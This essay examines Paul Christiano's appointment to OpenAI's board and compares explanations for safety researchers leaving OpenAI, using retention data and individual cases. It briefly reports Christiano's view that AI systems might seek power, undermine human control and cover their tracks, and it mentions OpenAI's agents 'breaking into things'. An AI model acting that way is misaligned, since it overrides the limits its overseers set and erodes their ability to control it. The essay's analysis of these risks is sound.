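On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's nonprofit parent appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on training models from human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

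According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Christiano has a seat on the Foundation's board and on its Safety and Security Committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported more broadly that he was joining both boards. In his government job, he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government will lose his help with that work.

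How much power this gives him depends on the committee's authority. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* says the committee has final authority over the release of new models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses weaker wording. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions."

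Suppose the internal group recommends delaying a model for three months and Altman says no. On the first description, the committee could refuse to release the model. The framework describes the committee only as overseeing the decision, which might mean it can block the decision or might mean it can only ask hard questions afterwards. The Foundation can replace the company's directors, but that would be a drastic way to settle a dispute over one model. OpenAI's board took a similarly drastic step in 2023 when it fired Altman, who was reinstated within days.

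In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these numbers expressed his own beliefs and didn't come from a precise model.

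Christiano argues that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research by themselves, and that each improvement they make would then produce more and better automated researchers. OpenAI has predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. He thinks that once AI systems can do this, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

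The second step is that those systems might undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks. Christiano has long thought this possible because developers train agents to get as much reward as they can. He says recent incidents suggest the danger is more than theoretical. If people build superintelligence without much more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently and thinks most people could die.

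The first step is more doubtful, at least on short timescales. The Next Web notes two caveats in OpenAI's own account of its agents' research progress. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they successfully completed over six months had needed human intervention at least once. Christiano's uncertainty about timing allows for this, and 4% is not a confident prediction of disaster next year.

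These are the fears of the traditional school, and the Foundation's announcement praised Christiano for taking seriously the possibility that AI could be catastrophic and for thinking that developers must prepare before systems reach more dangerous levels. A few months earlier, an OpenAI representative had told reporters that existential safety was not a thing.

The appointment dismayed some people in AI safety. In the discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter was "sad and disappointed" and argued that working with OpenAI had historically led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave with less integrity. This could easily be true of some of them, since people who depend on a company for access and influence have reasons to soften their criticism of it. But Christiano began by saying publicly that OpenAI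 was failing to make the risk acceptable, which someone seeking the company's favor would be unlikely to do.

More worryingly, OpenAI may get the benefit of his reputation without giving him much influence. He seems to have anticipated this. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing the company's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." By that standard, the appointment proves little until the committee has visibly changed a decision that OpenAI's executives wanted to make.

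### The tax form, the fellowship and the newsroom

Critics also point to OpenAI's tax filing. thezvi writes that the form no longer mentions safety under the organisation's "most significant activities." This is very probably the same change that Gioino reported, the removal of "safely" from the mission statement. Form 990, which American nonprofits file each year, asks them to briefly describe their "mission or most significant activities" in a single entry, so the two reports are probably not separate pieces of evidence.

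The form is also a poor guide to researchers' daily work, since removing an adverb from it wouldn't take chips away from anyone at OpenAI. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that alignment research was "central to our mission," but this doesn't prove much either, because adding a word to a document is as easy as removing one. The paused training runs are better evidence than either the form or that statement.

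OpenAI also announced a fellowship alongside its policy proposals in April 2026. Nate Soares described it as a programme to investigate public wealth funds, four-day workweeks and "containment playbooks," which are plans for dealing with dangerous AI systems after their release. A fellowship can help outsiders do useful research, but it's cheap for a company of OpenAI's size, and only the containment playbooks have much to do with keeping control of AI.

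Adrien Ecoffet led a group of OpenAI researchers that suggested many of the April proposals. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, he said it was reasonable to be sceptical, that "at this stage these are just words," and that OpenAI would need to do much more.

The safety page of OpenAI's newsroom gives a rough idea of what the company now calls safety. Between 7 October and 9 November 2026, it listed nine items. One was about detecting misalignment in frontier models, and another was Control Room. The rest included protections for teenagers, the disruption of deceptive influence operations, a cybersecurity product, and an update to the rules for how models should behave. Most of the items concern product safeguards or preventing misuse. But the newsroom is written for the public, and roon says the alignment researchers have their own blog.

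## How much a clash of outlook can explain

OpenAI kept doing safety research while Altman distanced himself from traditional AI safety, so his outlook didn't make the research impossible. It could still have driven away many of the people who did it. Written out as an argument, the vibes explanation has three premises:

1. Altman's outlook differs from that of traditional safety researchers.
2. The difference affected their work, or their willingness to stay.
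3. It accounts for the departures better than the alternatives do.

The first premise is true, and the second is probably true of some people. The third is much harder to defend.

### Who disagreed with Altman

The traditional school thinks researchers have to solve the control problem before anyone builds very capable systems, and Altman disagrees. But the vibes explanation works only if the people who left belonged to that school. Someone who thinks nobody should build AGI yet will rarely take a job at a company that exists to build it, so OpenAI's safety researchers had already accepted a good part of Altman's view when they joined.

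The explanation is most likely to fit people who worked on future systems. According to Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and unprepared for it. He suspected others had left for similar reasons, but he couldn't speak for all of them.

Some safety researchers had recently supported Altman. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed the letter calling for his return in November 2023, and Miles Brundage was among the first. Employees had reasons to sign whatever they thought of Altman, since their colleagues were watching and the company might have collapsed, and at least one signer later had second thoughts. But someone who found Altman's way of thinking intolerable would not have hurried to bring him back.

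### How an outlook turns into a resignation

People usually don't quit over a difference in outlook until something happens to make them act on it. At OpenAI, the difference seems to have come up often in ordinary decisions. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati frequently had to settle arguments between safety-first researchers and a more gung-ho commercial team. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people who thought mainly about AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized," and that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about AI's risks crucial.

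A clash of outlook can also lead to departures through budgets. A chief executive might have 1,000 spare chips that both the alignment team and the team training the next model want. If she thought alignment had to come first, and had no investors to please, she might give the alignment team 600. But she thinks, as Altman said in 2023, that work on capabilities and work on alignment are "almost the same thing," so she gives it 100 and sincerely believes that the other 900 will help safety too. The alignment team falls behind. Its leader reminds her of an earlier promise, gets no more chips, stops trusting her and takes a job at a rival that has chips to spare.

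He could truthfully say he left because of the broken promise, the pressure to ship products, his loss of trust or the better job. He might never mention the difference in outlook that led to all of these.

So the explanations aren't exclusive, and a researcher who complains about compute may still have left because of Altman's outlook. This helps the vibes explanation, but it also makes it too easy to defend, because almost any complaint about a company can be traced to what its chief executive believes.

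A fairer test changes one thing at a time, by imagining a chief executive with traditional views running the same company, with the same investors and rivals. If she would give the alignment team 600 chips, outlook explains the whole shortage. If commercial pressure would force her down to 150, outlook explains only 50 of the 500 missing chips.

Nobody can test how OpenAI would have acted under a chief executive with a different outlook, but Anthropic is a fairly close comparison. Its chief executive takes the traditional worries very seriously, and it still dropped its promise to pause. Altman's own conduct also suggests that events can influence the budget more than his outlook does. In the summer of 2026, only months after The New Yorker published the "vibes" remark, he moved a lot of compute to alignment and monitoring because OpenAI's agents had started breaking into things.

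### What the rival explanations predict

The vibes explanation has at least five rivals, and each makes different predictions about who should leave OpenAI, when, and for where.

| Explanation | Who should leave | When | For where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clash of outlook | Researchers from the traditional school | When Altman's approach becomes clear to them | Nonprofits, universities or government, more than other frontier laboratories |
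| Broken commitments | People whose work depended on a promise | Soon after the promise fails | Anywhere that offers the missing resources, including rivals |
| Commercial pressure | Researchers of any kind whose work doesn't sell | When products take over | Places with more freedom; other commercial laboratories should lose people too |
| Distrust of Altman | People who dealt with him closely, whatever their views on AI | After a confrontation, or after November 2023 | Any company he doesn't run |
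| Better offers | Whoever rivals want most, especially people who make models more capable | When rivals raise money or shares vest | The best-paying laboratory or a start-up |
| Ordinary turnover | Everyone, at similar rates | Spread over the years | Anywhere |

The timing of the 2024 departures suggests that distrust and broken commitments explain them better than a clash of outlook does. Altman dismissed "traditional AI safety thinkers" in January 2023, and OpenAI published its case for iterative deployment that February. Anyone who objected to his outlook could have left then, but the departures came after the board crisis and after the superalignment team had failed to get the compute it was promised.

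Kokotajlo's account has the same order of events. He had begun to think about leaving before the crisis, but told Goldman that the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety "sealed the deal." He felt that Altman and Brockman had been consolidating power since then, though he admitted he couldn't see what was happening behind the scenes. He also complained that OpenAI had betrayed "the plan that we had as of 2022," under which AI companies would measure long-term risks and make voluntary commitments that could serve as a template for laws. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models.

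Still, the staff also learned from those directors' removal whose outlook had prevailed. Sutskever's case is similarly mixed, since Fortune (2024) reports that he accused Altman of a lack of candour and also warned that Altman was neglecting AI's risks.

If commercial pressure drives researchers away, laboratories that Altman doesn't run should lose them too, and Google DeepMind has. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer who says that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing, which was one of Brundage's complaints about OpenAI. Most of these people weren't safety researchers, but they had a clash of outlook with their employer that didn't depend on anyone's personal vibes. According to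 Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, who complained of pressures at Anthropic, wrote that he had seen them "within myself" as well as in the organisation.

Money influences where AI researchers work. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI has offered more stock than its competitors and let new employees' options vest faster, which a company does when it is afraid of losing people. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, left DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026, and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced two days later that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic.

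But money doesn't explain the best-known safety resignations well. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, and Brundage left to work independently. It might explain more of the moves to rivals. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) relays a remark by the writer Jacob Silverman that most departing safety researchers join competing laboratories, and that their resignation letters are "de facto cover letters." That seems too cynical, because a researcher who wanted to do the same work with more support would also join a competitor. And Amodei refused to match Meta's enormous salary offers, so the people who chose Anthropic weren't simply taking the most cash, although its shares later became extremely valuable.

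Ordinary turnover looks most plausible for the summer of 2026. Johannes Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal and Joshua Achiam left OpenAI then, as did Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, after less than a year. But Axios reports that the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy left at around the same time, as the company prepared for a stock market listing. A disagreement about superintelligence wouldn't explain why the chief revenue officer left. According to Fortune, the heads of OpenAI's video app and science division had announced their departures in April. One of Axios' sources called the executive departures a long-overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, but that explanation is convenient for an insider and may not apply to the safety staff.

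### From a list to a rate

The lists of departures that critics often use to support the vibes explanation are less reliable than they look. In 2024 Fortune counted Brockman among OpenAI's departed executives while he was on a sabbatical, and two years later he was choosing replacements for executives who had left. Barret Zoph, who most recently ran enterprise sales, left in late 2024, came back in early 2026 and left again five months later, so he accounts for two departures.

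Even an accurate list of departures doesn't give a departure rate, because it leaves out the people who stayed. Suppose that in one year 12 safety researchers leave one laboratory and three leave another, and the first gets four times as many headlines. If the first employed 200 safety researchers and the second employed 15, their departure rates were 6% and 20%. If 15% of other researchers left the first laboratory and 20% left the second, safety researchers were less likely to leave than their colleagues at the first and equally likely to leave at the second. Neither laboratory has a special problem keeping safety researchers, though a list of the 15 who left would suggest that both do.

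Growth also distorts lists of departures. OpenAI went from about 770 employees to 1,700 in under a year, according to Obsolete. If a tenth of the staff left every year, the annual list would grow from 77 names to 170 even if employees were no less happy than before.

#### Kokotajlo's estimate

Kokotajlo gave one of the few estimates of how many people worked on AGI safety at OpenAI. He said the number had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024, which would mean that about 14 people, or 47%, had left. He was estimating from his own knowledge of the company, and Goldman's article neither lists the 30 nor explains who counted as AGI safety staff. But it names 12 people who had left, including Kokotajlo, so 14 is believable. If he counted Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired that April, at least one of the 14 didn't choose to leave.

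The estimate grew as people repeated it. Two months later, Fortune wrote that "around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff" had departed, a group that would include people who built product safeguards, whom Kokotajlo wasn't counting. Obsolete wrote that "more than half" of the staff focused on AGI safety had left.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, provides a rough baseline for the whole company. Of the people OpenAI hired between 2021 and early 2023, 67% were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If people left at a steady rate, OpenAI lost about 18% of that group each year, or 12.5% over eight months. At that rate, about four of Kokotajlo's 30 colleagues would have left between January and August 2024. Fortune (2025) instead describes the group as people hired over the previous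 two years, which would raise the expected number to about seven.

Fourteen is well above either figure, so ordinary turnover almost certainly doesn't explain the departures of 2024 by itself. Something was driving out the people who worked on AGI safety in particular. The comparison can't show whether the cause was Altman's outlook or the missing compute, because both would have affected the same people.

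#### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Nolan reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. The figures measure how many people each laboratory hired for every one who left.

| Laboratory | Still employed after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki Data) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
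| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

OpenAI looks worse than DeepMind on retention and much better on hires per departure. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the spring of 2023, so it may have deteriorated since SignalFire measured it. But the ratio also depends heavily on hiring, so a laboratory that doubles its staff every year will look good even if many people leave.

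A rough correction for this is possible. Zeki Data estimates that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022. A laboratory that started a year with 100 such people, grew by 97% and hired 5.7 for each one who left must have hired about 118 and lost about 21, or 14% of its average staff of about 148. Anthropic grew by 152% a year, and the same calculation gives about 4%.

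These rates combine several years' growth with one year's ratio, so they could easily be off by a few percentage points. Both may also make the companies look better at keeping staff than they are, because a fast-growing company has many new employees. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warns that both companies' short histories make retention hard to assess. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) puts attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9%.

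OpenAI therefore seems to lose researchers and engineers about three times as fast as Anthropic. This is evidence that people like working at OpenAI less, but most of these staff don't work on safety. The vibes explanation doesn't explain why an engineer who never thinks about extinction would leave, whereas distrust, commercial pressure or a better offer could.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. The ratio for DeepMind, which Altman had never run, was nearly 11, so the OpenAI ratio alone does not show that engineers left because of him. As SignalFire pointed out, DeepMind's larger, longer-serving staff explains some of the difference between the two ratios. But Anthropic was still attracting people from DeepMind, and a quarter of those in Nolan's figures who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went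 there.

None of these figures separates safety researchers from everyone else. Sharma and Jacob Coxon both left Anthropic in 2026 with warnings, so safety resignations aren't unique to OpenAI, but a list of names isn't enough to calculate either company's resignation rate. A useful comparison would require each laboratory to publish how many safety researchers it employed at the start of a year, how many resigned, how many it fired, and the same numbers for its other researchers. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would count among the safety researchers it fired.

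### Joshua Achiam

The vibes explanation fits Achiam poorly, because he started out with the views that should have driven him away. He joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and specialised in safe exploration, which means keeping a system that learns by trial and error from making dangerous errors. He testified in Musk's lawsuit that Musk had called him a jackass in front of colleagues during an argument about AI safety. According to The Paper's *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (2026), colleagues including Dario Amodei thanked Achiam afterwards, and he received a golden statue of a jackass with an inscription urging him to remain one for the sake of safety.

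In November 2023, days after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, Achiam published a long defence of him. He wrote that in 2019 he had strongly opposed commercialising OpenAI's work and thought people should make AGI very safe before using it for almost anything. In 2020 he told Altman, in front of colleagues, that releasing something was a terrible idea. Achiam thought a normal chief executive would have fired him, but Altman took him seriously and asked for his advice.

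Achiam didn't leave with Amodei's group that winter. By 2023 he had changed his mind, because he thought releasing ChatGPT and its predecessors had taught OpenAI an enormous amount about safety. He had come to see safety as a negotiation, among everyone affected, over how much risk to accept.

A defender of the vibes explanation could fairly say that it predicts this, since the people who come round to Altman's view stay and the others go. But that means a clash of outlook didn't have to end in a resignation, at least when Altman listened. It also doesn't explain why Achiam eventually left.

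His testimony has limits. He disclosed that he worked for OpenAI and stood to gain financially from it, and he wrote in a week when nearly the whole staff was backing Altman. He could speak only for his own conversations, in which he felt Altman had been fully candid. Although he defended Altman, he thought the board's quarrel with Altman had come from longstanding philosophical, personal and political issues, so he gave differences of outlook some part in it.

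Achiam also suggested that other people might feel deceived because Altman understands their positions so well that they take his understanding for a promise to act. When Altman agrees with something in principle, he isn't saying that he will do it. This closely fits Kokotajlo's story of urging Altman to pivot to safety. Kokotajlo could reasonably have lost confidence in him even if Altman never said anything false. It doesn't fit Amodei's story about the Microsoft deal, in which Altman allegedly denied that a written provision existed.

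In early July 2026, about five months into his job as chief futurist, Achiam announced that he would leave on the 24th. He said that he had no particular reason and had been thinking about leaving for a long time. Now that the whole world could see what AI was becoming, he thought he could serve the mission from outside a frontier laboratory.

Yicai's *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (2026) calls his exit typical of an exodus of OpenAI's safety faction. It describes the futurist job as nominal and says he had lost the right to review products before launch. It's not clear that he ever had that right, even when he ran the mission alignment team. But Yicai may be right that he had been sidelined, and people who have been sidelined often say they are leaving for no particular reason.

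Achiam doesn't seem to have been afraid of criticising OpenAI, though. He did so to Altman's face in 2020, and in October 2026 he said publicly that the company had disclosed too little about why it fired the three researchers. If he had left in protest, he would probably have said so. He had joined as an intern at 25 and was leaving at 34 with a two-year-old son, and people leave jobs after nine years for many reasons.
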